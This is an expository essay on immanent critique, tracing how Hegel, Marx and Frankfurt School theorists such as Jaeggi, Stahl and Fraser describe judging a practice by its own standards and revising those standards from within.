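# Immanent critique from Hegel to critical theory, and whether standards can be revised from within

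## What it means to judge a practice by its own standards

Immanent critique is a method of criticism in philosophy and social theory. The critic judges a belief, a practice or a society by its own standards, and holds that this may change those standards as well as the conduct. The German philosopher Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel (1770–1831) developed the method for claims to knowledge, and Karl Marx applied it to the state and the capitalist economy. Since the 1930s it has been a shared method of the Frankfurt School, a loose tradition of philosophers and social theorists that began at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. Theodor W. Adorno belonged to the school's first generation, Jürgen Habermas led the second, and Axel Honneth is a leading figure of the third. Rahel Jaeggi and Titus Stahl have written the most detailed recent accounts of how the method is supposed to work.

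Philosophers apply immanent critique to both theories and social practices (Stahl, 2019, *Immanent Critique*). Theories are easier to criticize this way because someone has written down their assumptions, and a critic can show that those assumptions lead to problems. A practice such as marriage or hiring has no author, and its participants may disagree about its purpose or may never have considered it.

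A standard is whatever a critic measures a practice, a belief or an agent against, and a norm is a standard that guides conduct. Descriptions and norms differ in what needs correcting when they do not match the world. If a map shows a bridge where there is none, the map is wrong, but if drivers ignore a speed limit, we usually conclude that the drivers are wrong. Immanent critics also consider that the norm may be at fault. In *Between Forms of Life and Immanent Criticism*, Susen (2022) reports that, on Jaeggi's account, the critic measures reality against the norm and also the norm against reality.

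### One society and three critics

Take a society whose members believe that talent and hard work should decide who gets ahead.

An external critic judges a society by a standard she justifies independently of what its members believe or do. The political philosopher John Rawls held that inequalities are permissible only if they benefit the worst off, and the Oxford philosopher Rachel Fraser mentions his principle as one a critic might start from (Fraser (2023), in *The Limits of Immanent Critique*). Suppose that in a meritocratic society the gifted do rise, while the ungifted end up poor and gain nothing from the others' success. By Rawls's principle, this society is unjust however perfectly it rewards merit. A convinced meritocrat will answer that nobody there ever accepted Rawls's principle.

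An internal critic holds a society's members to an ideal they already have. In Fraser's version, they think that the most talented should rise to the top, but birth does more than talent or effort to determine a person's prospects, so something is wrong by their own standard. The critic leaves the ideal unchanged, assumes that the society could live up to it, perhaps by opening the best schools to poor children, and objects only that it has not done so.

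The immanent critic looks more closely at the ideal and finds two parts. The first is that work and talent, not birth, should determine how people's lives go. The second is that unequal outcomes are acceptable so long as talent produced them. If members live by both parts, talented people win and may keep what they have won. They use some of it to give their children tutors, introductions and a house in the right district. Eventually, even if nobody cheats, inherited advantage counts for more than talent, and the society violates the first part of its ideal.

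Fraser offers the story as an illustration and does not commit herself to its truth. Its truth matters, though, because the critic has to show that a meritocratic society will *invariably* end up this way. Perhaps a stiff inheritance tax and good public schools could keep parental advantage in check, and perhaps a meritocrat could accept both without giving up either part of the ideal. If so, the failure is correctable, and the critique is internal rather than immanent. Deciding which kind of critique applies requires a causal claim about how the society works, as well as a reading of the ideal, which is one reason the Frankfurt School has always wanted to combine philosophy with social science.

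### Practical contradiction

A practice is in practical contradiction when following its norms leads to violations of those same norms. In Fraser's schema, such a norm is structurally self-undermining because adopting it gives rise to violations of it.

The contradiction is causal, not logical. The instruction "shut the door and leave it open" contradicts itself, so we know it will fail without trying it. The two parts of the meritocratic ideal are logically consistent, and they might coexist indefinitely in a society where nobody had children. They conflict in practice because parents love their children.

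Fraser also gives an example with only one person, John, who resolves to revise his beliefs by conditionalization, the rule in probability theory for adjusting degrees of belief to new evidence. The resolution makes him so nervous about revising his beliefs that he can't conditionalize. He never manages to follow his rule, whereas the meritocrats follow theirs for a generation or more before violations begin. Fraser's schema covers both cases because it requires only that someone adopt the norm.

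In *Oppressive Forms of Life* (2024), Stahl describes a looser variety, in which following a practice's norm keeps the practice from reaching goals that are equally its own. The stock example, which goes back to Hegel, fits this description. In a society organized around paid work, people expect to earn a living and a place in it by selling their labour. If the labour market also tends to put many of them out of work, as the critics argue, it shuts them out of the social life they expected to enter through it.

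Many failures to live up to a norm give no reason to think worse of the norm itself. A famine may stop villagers from being hospitable, or a hypocritical host may turn guests away while praising hospitality to the neighbours. But there would be reason to think worse of the norm if following it caused the failure, for example if the village's open doors drew so many guests that no household could feed them.

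### Forms of life

Critics in this tradition seldom aim at a single norm. In *Critique of Forms of Life*, Jaeggi targets the form of life, a connected set of social practices, institutions and attitudes, such as the nuclear family or the working life of white-collar professionals. In an example of Jaeggi's that appears in LSE's *Book Review* (2019), family life with children consists partly of shared habits but also depends on political and economic conditions, such as whether there is any public childcare.

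A form of life goes deeper than a lifestyle. Nobody can have a form of life alone, and a person who changes her habits usually stays in the same one, as Susen notes. It gives people default ways of acting and expectations that others will hold them to, even where no law or written code does.

Jaeggi argues that forms of life have standards of their own because they are attempts to solve problems. Unlike a river, which has no purpose and so cannot fail, a family is made up of people who are trying to do something, such as bring up children, and who have some idea, however hazy, of what doing it well would involve. The critic can start from that idea.

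A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Jaeggi leaves it unclear whether attitudes, actions or the relation between them make a form of life so resistant to change. This matters because a critic who argues that a form of life produces its own failures has to be able to distinguish that form of life from its surroundings. Otherwise she cannot tell a practical contradiction from a failure with an outside cause, such as a famine.

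### Why two kinds of critique did not seem enough

An external critic can condemn any society, even one with no internal conflict, but *What is Immanent Critique?* (Stahl 2013) explains why she has trouble justifying her criticism. She seems to need access to a moral truth that she can establish without examining how the people she criticizes reason. Even if she has it, they can ask why a standard from elsewhere should concern them more than the standards they live by. She might appeal only to principles that hold for everyone, but Stahl thinks this leaves her with a minimal morality that can't help with questions about what paid work or childcare arrangements do to people's lives. These difficulties don't make external standards false, since a critic can be right about cruelty even when her audience won't listen. But critics who wanted to change a society by giving its members reasons needed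 those members to listen.

Internal critique starts from a premise that the members already accept, but it can justify only modest demands. Stahl imagines a country whose foreign-policy makers see themselves as supremely concerned with human rights, while its actions abroad show no regard for them. A critic can point out the mismatch, but the officials can remove it either by changing the policy or by giving up the talk of human rights, and a demand for consistency gives them no reason to prefer one to the other. If they had never professed any concern for human rights, the internal critic would have had no grounds for criticising them.

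Fraser illustrates the same limit with two eighteenth-century feminists. Mary Wollstonecraft argued that women should be educated because it would make them better wives and more sensible mothers, which her readers already wanted. Olympe de Gouges argued for women's education because women are the equals of men, and so asked her society to adopt a standard it did not have. Wollstonecraft's argument could have secured every school she asked for without changing the standard by which men judged women.

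Immanent critics hope to reach conclusions as far-reaching as de Gouges's from a starting point closer to Wollstonecraft's. In an 1843 letter to Arnold Ruge, Marx wrote of developing new principles for the world out of its existing ones, and most of the later tradition took up the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) presents immanent critique as a third model, in which the critic draws her standards from norms, often implicit, that the society she criticizes depends on.

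Jaeggi stresses that the critic begins with a society's norms but does not end with them. Stahl stresses that practices contain norms that participants may never have acknowledged, and that a critic can use these to judge both what people do and what they profess. These two claims are often conflated, but norms can change without anyone uncovering a hidden one, as in the merit example, where everybody openly endorses the ideal. A critic can also uncover a hidden norm and leave it unchanged.

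### Stahl's three questions

Stahl asks in what sense unacknowledged standards exist, how a critic can know what they are, and why they should give anyone a reason to act. He thinks a theory of immanent critique must answer all three questions to be even remotely plausible.

An ordinary office can illustrate the difficulty. The written policy makes overtime voluntary, and everyone who works there would say it is. On most evenings half the staff leave on time, but those who leave apologize on their way out and get cold looks from the rest.

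An office can seem to have a norm of staying late even though half the staff don't stay and nobody would state the norm if asked. The norm is therefore not a regularity in what people do, nor part of what they consciously believe about their work. Stahl's question about existence is what else it could consist in.

Even if he gets an answer, and the cold looks and apologies somehow make up the norm, they fit the rules "stay late", "never leave before the manager" and "never leave while a colleague is still busy" equally well. A critic who picks one of these rules needs a reason to choose it. This is the question about knowledge, and interviews will not settle it when the staff sincerely deny that any such rule exists.

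Even if a critic had identified the rule beyond doubt, the question would remain why anybody should stay late. A standard has normative authority when it gives people real reasons to follow it, but people can accept a standard, and even enforce it on each other, when it has no such authority. Fraser borrows an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, the rule of etiquette that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person. The rule exists, but a guest can break it without doing anything wrong.

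The meritocrats state their ideal, so a critic can easily show that it exists and what it is. The question of what reason anyone has to care about that ideal is as hard to answer here as in the office example. A practical contradiction does not answer it, because someone with no reason to care about merit has no obvious reason to mind that rewarding merit defeats itself. Fraser thinks immanent critics cannot answer it on their own terms.

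It also matters who helped set the standards. In *Oppressive Forms of Life*, Stahl considers forms of life in which a subordinated group has little say in what the shared practices are for. Such a form of life may meet its own standards because the people with the most to complain about had no part in setting them, though they may later object.

### The case of a single agent

We can imagine a case without other people, in which a single agent's only standards are its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake.

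Such an agent can easily correct its means. If John took up conditionalization to have accurate beliefs, he can see that it is not helping and drop it. But suppose John wants to conditionalize for its own sake. He can still notice that he wants it too anxiously to succeed. He might even train himself to care about it less, but only in order to conditionalize more. His failure gives him no reason to think that conditionalizing was not worth wanting.

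A norm can even appear to support itself. Fraser imagines endorsing, for no reason, the rule never to wear matching socks, and then arguing that abandoning the rule would be a mistake because it would make one less likely to wear odd socks. She rightly rejects this argument, since people could use the same reasoning to justify keeping any rule they happened to have. Yet an agent that can judge only by its final goals seems to be in the same position as the person with the sock rule. It can judge a change to those goals only by how well the change would serve its current ones, and the change would usually serve them badly. If people can learn from a society's failures that its ideal was the wrong one, can such an agent learn that one of its final goals is wrong?

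## How a failed test changes the standard itself in Hegel

In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel explained how a test can change the standard it applies. The book starts with claims to knowledge and later turns to whole ways of life. Hegel started from a problem raised by Immanuel Kant, who wanted to know why metaphysicians kept producing confident systems that contradicted one another when they tried to establish by thought alone what God and the soul are like.

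### Reason as its own judge

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argued that our reason tempts us to claim too much, and that we can use the same reason to discover this. He compared his book to a court that reason sets up to separate its justified claims from its groundless ones. The court's law also had to come from reason, or a metaphysician could have dismissed the verdict as one more opinion.

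In *Hegel's Conception of Immanent Critique*, Karin de Boer traces the modern idea of immanent critique back to this book. She describes Kant's law as the demand that knowledge get its content from intuition, never from reason alone. Intuition is Kant's word for the way objects are present to us in space and time. A proof that the soul is immortal fails this demand because nobody could experience an immortal soul.

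Kant also thought the temptation to ignore the demand was natural and unavoidable, so reason produces both the error and its cure. De Boer points out that Kant has to treat the self-critical side of reason as more essential than the side that errs, and that he doesn't explain why. A metaphysician could answer that speculation about God is the proper use of reason and that Kant's restriction is the aberration. A critic who finds two tendencies in the same thing and judges one by the other needs a reason for not doing the reverse.

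### The foreign court

Hegel never used the term "immanent critique". Luiz Repa (2019) notes in *A essência da crítica* that similar phrases appear in the work of Hegel's follower Karl Rosenkranz and his opponent Friedrich Adolf Trendelenburg. Hegel's only text on criticism itself is an 1802 essay that opened a journal he edited with his friend Friedrich Schelling. Scholars still disagree about which of them wrote the essay.

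In *The Essence of Philosophical Criticism Generally*, Hegel and Schelling ask for a standard that depends neither on the critic nor on the work she criticizes. They find it in the "Idea of philosophy", and they think there is only one such idea because reason itself is one. Some works contain the idea in a stunted form. In those works, the critic can show what the author was reaching for and remove whatever kept him from it. The author has no grounds for complaint, because he was already trying to meet the standard she applies.

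Other works lack the idea altogether, and the critic can only reject them. Their authors do not recognize her standard, so they see her as "a foreign court of judgment", and the dispute becomes one person's opinion against another's. Repa describes this as a dilemma, because the critic has to presuppose her standard but the people furthest from it have no reason to accept it. The essay recommends that she show that these opponents are not philosophers at all, but any critic could say that about anyone.

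### Where to get a standard

In the Introduction to the *Phenomenology* (1807), Hegel argues that a philosopher who has true knowledge cannot simply assure everyone else that their knowledge is worthless, because they can give him the same assurance about his (section 76 in modern editions).

Hegel then raises what philosophers call the problem of the criterion (section 81). To test a claim to knowledge we need a standard, but at the start of the inquiry we have not yet justified one. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus had argued that we cannot settle a dispute about the criterion of truth without an agreed criterion, and cannot agree on one without settling the dispute. In *The Problem of the Criterion and Hegel's Model for Epistemic Infinitism*, Scott Aikin (2010) restates the problem by saying that we can know our test for knowledge is reliable only if we can already tell which cases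 are knowledge.

Thomas Schulte's *The Transformation of ‘Self-Consciousness’ in Hegel’s Phenomenology* (2021) follows the Hegel scholar Terry Pinkard in stressing that, for Hegel, the problem of finding a standard threatens to stop the investigation before it begins. Hegel can't start without a standard, but if he already had one, he wouldn't need the investigation. Even a good standard would not be enough, because it would be ours, and the person whose knowledge we were examining would not have to recognize it (section 83).

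Hegel's solution is that this person has already supplied a standard. Anyone who claims to know something distinguishes the thing as it is in itself from her knowledge of it (section 82). If I say that the shop is open and then find it shut, I admit that I was wrong. I can admit this only because my claim was about the shop, not my state of mind. "Consciousness" is Hegel's word for a knower who draws this distinction, and a "shape of consciousness" is such a knower together with a general view of what is real and how we know it. By telling us what she takes to be true, she tells us what her knowledge has to match. We can then check her knowledge against that standard without bringing in our own (section 84). She makes the comparison herself, so we only have to look on (section 85).

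J. N. Findlay, in *Analysis of the Text*, observes that this looks like subjective idealism, since the knower seems only to compare some of her ideas with others. On his more generous reading, things in themselves are always present to us more or less adequately, and a knower replaces a poor view of them with a better one. Hegel needs something like the second reading because, although the standard may be the knower's own, she would never fail the test if its result were also up to her.

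### When the comparison fails

Hegel describes what happens next in a few compressed sentences of section 85, so an example may help, though it is not the kind he uses. A doctor believes that being healthy means having no complaints, so she finds out who is healthy by asking. One patient tells her he feels fine and dies the next day of a burst artery.

Her first thought is to repair her knowledge by asking more questions, more carefully. But the patient had answered truthfully, and other patients who feel fine die in the same way. So she starts measuring blood pressure, which changes what she means by health as well as how she checks for it. As long as health meant having no complaints, a patient who felt fine was healthy. Now he can feel fine and be ill. She had taken the absence of complaints for health itself, but it was only how health appears to someone who relies on asking.

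Hegel describes the same sequence in general terms. The knower finds that her knowledge does not match its object and tries to change the knowledge. But the object, as she understood it, belonged to that way of knowing, so it changes too. She realizes that what she took to be there in itself was there only for her. The standard has failed along with the knowledge it was supposed to measure, so the test was "also an examination of the standard of knowing". Hegel calls this change "experience" (section 86). He calls the series of such changes a path of despair, because after ordinary doubt people usually go back to what they believed before, and here the knower can't (section 78).

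He writes as though any mismatch would have this effect, which is too strong. If the doctor misreads her notes, she can correct the mistake by rereading them without changing her idea of health. The argument is plausible only for standards that settle what kind of thing there is to know. Schulte mentions a philosopher who gives up empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from the senses, for rationalism, the view that it comes from reason. The philosopher changes her mind about both how we know things and what we have to grasp to know anything. Rereading the notes corresponds to internal critique, while immanent critique requires a repair that changes the standard.

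### What a refutation leaves behind

A sceptic might conclude from this that nobody knows what health is. Hegel thinks the sceptic has overlooked *which* view failed (section 79). The doctor has learned that a disease can kill people who never feel it, and any view of health she adopts from now on has to allow for that. Hegel calls this determinate negation, a refutation whose result keeps what could be learned from the particular view that failed. The sceptic keeps nothing from the failure, so he can only wait for the next theory and reject it too.

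This is convincing so far, but Hegel also claims that a new view arises immediately from the failure of the old one, and that the whole series of views is necessary and complete. The doctor's failure rules out one idea of health, but it doesn't determine whether she should study blood pressure or family history next. In his foreword to the English edition of Hegel's *Phenomenology of spirit* (1977), Findlay, a sympathetic reader, concedes that dialectic can take different routes to the same goal or to different ones. He adds that Hegel treated the same material differently in different books. If Findlay is right, a failure narrows the range of possible successors but doesn't settle which one follows. That is enough to answer the sceptic, but not to show that each step in the series is necessary.

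Hegel says that the step to the next standard happens "behind the back" of the person who takes it (section 87). The new object she faces consists largely of what she learned when her old view failed, but she does not notice this. She thinks she has come across some other object that does not fit her ideas, which is how we ordinarily suppose people discover their mistakes. Only Hegel's readers, who have followed her through both stages, see how they are connected, and he calls this insight "our addition".

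The doctor is better off than most of Hegel's knowers because she remembers her patient. Her students, who measure blood pressure from their first day, may think that health simply is what they measure. They have the better standard but could not explain why it is better. A critic who wants to give people reasons for changing their standards therefore has to tell them about the failures that led to their current ones, rather than just look on.

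### "Now is night"

The first knower in the *Phenomenology* holds a view Hegel calls sense-certainty. She thinks the richest and surest knowledge is of whatever is right in front of her, before she has applied any concepts to it. She takes the single thing here and now to be what is real.

In J. B. Baillie's translation, *The Phenomenology of Mind*, Hegel proposes a simple experiment. We ask what the Now is and answer that it is night-time. We write this down, on the grounds that a truth can't lose anything by being written down. At noon we read the note again and find that it has gone stale.

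If she had put a date and time on the note, it would still be true at noon. But dates and times belong to a system that covers any number of moments, and she had claimed to know this one without any such system. If she sticks to "now", the word fits noon as well as it fitted midnight. Either way, she is left with something general. She tries to repair her claim by saying that the truth lies in her own seeing, but someone else, who is also an "I", sees something different with equal right. Then she stops talking and points, but by the time she has pointed, the moment has gone.

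The next standard is perception. According to *The Phenomenology of Mind*, a perceiver takes her object to be something universal. One of Hegel's examples is salt, which is white, tart and cubical, and other things can have each of these properties. Ending up with something general was a failure by the standard of sense-certainty, but perceivers expect it, because that failure showed that general features were all anyone could hold on to. This is probably Hegel's clearest example of a standard changing because of the way it failed.

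Kenneth Westphal, in *Hegel's Phenomenological Method and Analysis of Consciousness* (2009), considers the argument a sound refutation, from within, of "knowledge by acquaintance", the idea that we can know a thing just by being directly aware of it. A defender of sense-certainty might still reply that she knew the night while it lasted and never claimed that her statement would stay true. She may say this, but it is then hard to see how she can distinguish knowing that it was night from having had a sensation of darkness. Hegel's experiment works against people who claim to know something. It does not rule out wordless awareness, and someone who looked at the night without claiming anything would have nothing to revise.

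### Antigone and Creon

Later in the book Hegel discusses the ancient Greek city, using Sophocles's play *Antigone* as his example. Two brothers have killed each other in a war over Thebes. Creon, the new ruler, honours the one who defended the city and forbids anyone to bury the other, Polynices, who attacked it. Their sister Antigone buries him anyway, and Creon condemns her.

Antigone and Creon each obey a law that their city recognizes. Creon stands for what *The Phenomenology of Mind* presents as human law, the customs everybody knows and the government that upholds them. Antigone obeys the divine law, which governs the family and requires it to bury its dead. The two laws ordinarily support each other, because families bring up citizens and the city protects families. But when somebody has to act, according to *The Phenomenology of Mind*, the deed disrupts this order. Antigone keeps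 the divine law and breaks the human one, and Creon does the reverse. She sees his decree only as a man's arbitrary violence, and he sees her piety only as disobedience.

This comes close to a practical contradiction, since each of them breaks one of the city's laws by keeping the other. The harm comes from their conscientiousness, not from weakness or hypocrisy. Hegel can grant that a traitor in the family is bad luck, like the famine that stops villagers from being hospitable, and still answer that the city would have survived it if its members had had some way of weighing the two laws against each other. They don't, because each of them takes one law as simply given, with women supposedly belonging by nature to the divine law and men to the human law. A city that fights wars and buries its dead will sooner or later need to weigh the two laws.

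Hegel uses Sophocles's *Antigone* to show how such an order can destroy itself, but he would need historical evidence, rather than a play, to show that it must. Athenian law forbade burying traitors in Attica but left open the possibility of burying them across the border, and nobody in the play considers such a compromise.

Hegel's account of what the failure teaches does not depend on whether the failure was inevitable. The article *From Ethical Substance to Reflection* interprets his Antigone as a conflict between norms that people follow without reflection and explicit norms that they can endorse for themselves. After such a conflict, people need to be able to say why a law should prevail in the case at hand, not just that it is the law. In the *Phenomenology* the Greek city gives way to a Roman world in which individuals count as legal persons. In the Greek city they had counted only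 as citizens or blood relations, and there was no place for an individual who acts on her own account, so the new order keeps something that the conflict brought out. Hegel does not think the new order is better in every way, because legal persons share little beyond equality before the law.

The believer in sense-certainty can move on to perception as soon as her note is no longer true. Antigone dies before she can adopt a new standard, and Creon's wife and son die too. Later people adopt the new standard, and they may never have heard of Thebes.

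### The aim that stays fixed

One standard, that concept and object should correspond, stays the same through all these changes. Hegel says in section 80 that the goal is the point where they do correspond and knowing no longer needs to go beyond itself. Sense-certainty fails because its adherent claims to grasp a single thing but ends up with something general. The Greek city fails because its members take it to be a harmonious order and it isn't one. Someone who did not mind such mismatches would have no reason to change anything. In the same way, the patient's death counted against the doctor's idea of health only because she already thought health had something to do with staying alive.

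So the lower standards change under a higher standard that stays the same. On its thinnest reading, the higher standard requires only that things be as we claim they are, and it would be odd to claim to know something while rejecting that requirement. Hegel also makes the bolder claim that nobody can rest until the aim is met. He says that thinking will disturb people who try to rest in thoughtlessness, and that reason will count against those who declare everything good of its kind. Others pride themselves on being cleverer than any truth, and he says we must leave them to themselves.

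His confidence about the first two groups is hard to share, because many people live comfortably with ideas that don't fit the facts. In his remark about the last group, he concedes that the test can change someone's standards only if they want to pass it.

Aikin describes the aim as satisfaction. On his reading of Hegel, we know something when we can answer questions from all sides and no longer feel doubts building. Our beliefs support one another in a circle, and we keep going round it, revising them as new doubts come up, without ever finishing. This account drops the final resting point but keeps a fixed aim, since we have to give up whatever fails to satisfy us. One worry is that people may stop doubting because they are afraid to ask questions. Aikin accepts this and concludes that knowledge needs a free society, in which nobody goes to prison for asking a question.

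### Did Hegel settle the outcome in advance?

De Boer objects that Hegel's fixed aim contains much more than a match between concept and object. She argues that from the outset he treats every standard in the *Phenomenology* as a limited version of reason, and that he has already decided that reason forms knowledge into a system and overcomes fixed oppositions such as that between inner and outer. Hegel had used both requirements in the essay of 1802, against contemporaries who wrote in fragments and against Kant. If both are in force from the first page, it is unsurprising that the book ends with a system in which every opposition has been overcome.

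De Boer finds the same pattern in Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1821). He can treat destructive forces, such as the market's tendency to produce poverty, as subordinate to the state only because he has posited the idea of the state as their common principle. More generally, she thinks a critic can call a standard immanent only by presenting it as universal or as essential to the thing criticized, although every standard comes from a particular time and place. History lends this some support, since Hegel judged Kant by standards Kant had not set, and Ludwig Feuerbach and Marx soon did the same to Hegel. De Boer would keep the method, but she thinks critics should admit their own part in producing the standards they claim to find.

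Westphal's defence of Hegel rests on the possibility of constructive self-criticism. As Schulte explains it, Westphal thinks that circular reasoning is vicious when people merely affirm beliefs that support one another, but not when they can question and replace any of them. Westphal takes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars the idea of a self-correcting enterprise that can put any claim in jeopardy, "though not all at once". This is a good answer to the sceptic but a weaker one to de Boer, because Westphal also attributes to Hegel five criteria that a theory of knowledge has to meet, and Schulte objects that these are in place before the testing starts. Schulte makes a similar complaint about Michael Forster, who thinks Hegel sets out to show that every rival to his own view is incoherent, which requires a standard of coherence settled in advance.

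Schulte's own reading answers de Boer more directly. He argues that Hegel has no finished measure of knowledge at the outset. Each knower fails by her own standard, the next standard develops out of her failure, and it becomes clear only at the end what absolute knowledge is. Repa reaches a similar view by comparing the Introduction of 1807 with the earlier essay. De Boer thinks Hegel's method stayed the same from 1802 onwards, whereas Repa thinks the Introduction solves the essay's dilemma, because there the standard for criticizing a view comes from that view itself.

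Repa and Schulte are right about what Hegel says he is doing and partly right about what he does. The experiment with the note requires only that someone claim to know that it is night, whether or not she cares about systems or reconciliation.

De Boer's objection is much stronger against the choice of the next standard. If Findlay is right that dialectic can take different routes, the failure alone cannot determine which one Hegel follows, and the obvious explanation is his preference for systems and reconciled oppositions. After Antigone's death, the Thebans might have concluded that a city has to live with two laws that will sometimes conflict, and that it should arrange its affairs so that fewer people die in those conflicts. Hegel instead keeps looking for an order that overcomes the conflict. Adorno later adopted determinate negation but rejected what *Adorno's Reconception of the Dialectic*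 (2011) calls Hegel's "systematizing agenda".

The same charge does not apply to the thinner aim that things be as we claim they are. As Schulte remarks, anyone troubled by the problem of the criterion already has some idea of what adequate knowledge would be. But Hegel never tests that aim, and it is unclear what could count as its failing. The doctor could give up her idea of health because she also wanted her patients to live, and their deaths gave her no reason to stop wanting that.

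## How a practice can fail by following its own rules in Marx

Marx looked for contradictions in how people's practices work, whereas Hegel looked for them in how people understand their world. According to Stahl, Hegel treated a practice as a unity that develops by becoming better justified. Marx thought that most practices are divided between groups with opposing interests, and that one group usually passes off its own view of the practice as an impartial description. A critic who takes that description as her standard may only be repeating the dominant group's account of itself, so she has to find out how the practice works before she can judge its professed standards.

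### Why "vulgar" criticism is not enough

Marx set out his programme in a letter to Arnold Ruge in September 1843. In the letter, which appears in *Letters from the Deutsch-Französische Jahrbücher*, he refuses to confront people with a finished system such as the one in Étienne Cabet's utopian novel *Voyage en Icarie*. He wants to begin with what already occupies them, which in Germany meant religion and politics. He considers the modern state a promising place to start because it assumes that reason has already been realized in it. The state therefore everywhere falls into a contradiction between "its ideal function and its real prerequisites".

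Marx's example is a dispute about parliaments. Some Germans wanted members to sit for social estates, such as the landed nobility, and others wanted a representative system. Marx thought the second party was objecting, in political terms, to the rule of private property over people. If a critic points this out, the party has to ask why property should rule anywhere else, so its victory is also its defeat. Here people outgrow a standard by taking it seriously. But Marx makes this sound easy when he writes that the world has long dreamed of something and need only become conscious of it to possess it. A member of the party could reply that he wanted only a better parliament, and Marx gives no way in the letter to show that he is wrong about what he wants.

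In the same year Marx set aside a long, unfinished manuscript on Hegel's theory of the state, known in English as *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right* and first published in 1927. Hegel had wanted an assembly of estates to mediate between the monarch and the people. Marx compares the assembly to a doctor who tries to settle a quarrel between a husband and wife. Soon the wife has to mediate between the doctor and her husband, and then the husband between the doctor and his wife.

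Marx distinguishes a "vulgar" critic, who only points out that the powers in the constitution conflict, from a "true" critic, who explains how the conflict arose. He compares the vulgar critic to people who once dismissed the Trinity because one is not three, whereas a true critic shows how the idea of the Trinity arose in the human mind. Marx explains the constitutional conflict by arguing that modern people lead two lives. In civil society, the sphere of work and trade, they pursue their private interests, but as citizens they are supposed to leave those interests behind. An assembly of estates has to treat them as both private individuals and citizens, which brings the conflict into the open. Redesigning the assembly won't remove the conflict, because it originates in this double life.

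Marx needs the explanation to find out whether a repair is possible, which is also why the critic of meritocracy needed a causal claim. He sometimes decided quickly that no repair was possible. In a passage Stahl quotes, he says that the state cannot overcome the gap between its administrators' good intentions and their means "except by abolishing itself". A reformer would want to know which reforms he had considered before concluding this.

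### An equal exchange that leaves a surplus

Marx's most detailed case is the wage. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), he assumes that every commodity sells at its value, which depends on the labour time normally needed to produce it. This assumption favours the capitalist because it rules out cheating as the source of profit. If profits came from cheating, an internal critic could demand honest dealing as the remedy.

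On this account, a worker sells his labour-power, his capacity to work for a day. Its value is the labour it takes to produce what he needs to live for a day. Marx supposes that this is six hours' labour, worth three shillings in his figures.

A capitalist buys cotton, the use of a spindle and a spinner's day. Marx first imagines that the spinner stops after six hours, having turned ten pounds of cotton into yarn and added three shillings to its value, exactly the amount of his wage. The capitalist gets back only the fifteen shillings he spent and "stares in astonishment". But he has paid for a whole day, and the spinner can work twelve hours even though six hours' labour is enough to keep him alive for a day. In twelve hours the spinner uses twice as much cotton and adds twice as much value for the same wage.

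| In shillings | Six hours' work | Twelve hours' work |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 10 | 20 |
| Wear of the spindle | 2 | 4 |
| Labour-power | 3 | 3 |
| Total cost | 15 | 27 |
| Value of the yarn | 15 | 30 |
| Surplus | 0 | 3 |

Marx calls the last three shillings surplus-value. Nobody has cheated anyone, since the capitalist paid the full value of the cotton, the spindle and the labour-power, and he sells the yarn for exactly what it is worth. Marx compares him to someone who hires a horse for the day and may use it all day. Marx says the difference between what labour-power costs and the value it produces is good luck for the buyer, but "by no means an injury to the seller".

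Marx's capitalist protests that he has earned the surplus because he invested money he could have squandered, supplied the cotton and supervised the work. Marx answers that the capitalist has yarn to show for his money, and that the spinner did him a service in return by spinning the cotton. Marx's only reply about supervision is that the capitalist's overseer and manager are trying to hide their smiles. This is a fair reply to an owner who pays others to supervise, but an owner who does it himself has done some work and could claim a manager's wage for it, though not any surplus left after paying himself.

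A more serious objection is that most economists today don't believe that labour time determines what things are worth. Without that premise, the table does not show that profit comes from the spinner's second six hours. It still shows that the spinner agrees on a price for his day in advance, and that whatever he makes during it belongs to his employer.

### How the rule of property turns into its opposite

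The employer could buy the spinner's day only because he already had money. Later in *Capital*, Marx imagines a master-spinner with £10,000 and asks how he got it. The economists answer, "By his own labour and that of his forefathers", which defends the fortune as well as explaining it. Marx accepts this for the sake of argument. In a footnote to the chapter on the wage, Marx quotes the economist Antoine Cherbuliez, who held that the law of appropriation started from every labourer's exclusive right to what he produces.

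Marx's master-spinner spends £8,000 on cotton, machinery and the like and £2,000 on wages, and sells the year's yarn for £12,000. He invests the £2,000 surplus in the same proportions and makes a further £400, which brings in £80 when he reinvests it. His forefathers may have worked for the original £10,000, but Marx says every atom of value in the £2,000 comes from unpaid labour, and the master now uses it to hire more spinners. If he keeps reinvesting all his surplus at this rate of return, his capital more than doubles in four years, and by then most of it is past surplus.

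In this way, a right to the product of one's own labour becomes a right to the product of other people's labour, and workers can't own what they make. Marx insists that this results from applying the laws of exchange and doesn't require anyone to break them. He thinks it is inevitable once workers are free to sell their labour-power.

Whether this is a practical contradiction depends on which rules belong to the practice. People keep the rule of exchanging equal values at every step, so that rule never defeats itself. The rule that property comes from one's own labour is reversed because people keep the first rule. But Marx says that property *seemed* to rest on labour, and that some such assumption was necessary because people who meet in a market as equals can get each other's goods only by giving up their own. A market can run without the assumption, since a buyer of yarn rarely asks how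 the seller came to own a mill, but people who say that the mill-owner has earned his mill need it.

The mill-owner's defender could instead hold that property is legitimate whenever it results from free exchanges, whoever did the work. This would remove the contradiction, just as Stahl's officials could remove theirs by giving up their talk of human rights. But the defender could then no longer appeal to hard work, and would need some other reason to respect the original £10,000.

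### When both sides are in the right

The rule of equal exchange also fails to settle the length of the working day that the worker sells. The day must be shorter than twenty-four hours, because he has to sleep, and longer than six for the capitalist to gain anything. Marx reports working days of eight to eighteen hours.

The capitalist argues that he has bought a day's labour-power and, like any buyer, wants to get as much use out of it as he can. Marx has the worker reply that, with a reasonable amount of work, he will last about thirty years, so each day's wage pays for one of 10,950 days. If the capitalist drives him so hard that he is finished in ten years, the capitalist uses up three days' labour-power for every day he pays for, and robs him of two-thirds of its value. The worker demands the value of his commodity, like every other seller, rather than asking for kindness.

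This is a good internal critique, but it is limited. By the same arithmetic, a capitalist who paid triple wages could wear the worker out in ten years without cheating him. The worker has shown that his labour-power is underpriced, but not that wearing out a human being in ten years is wrong whatever the wage.

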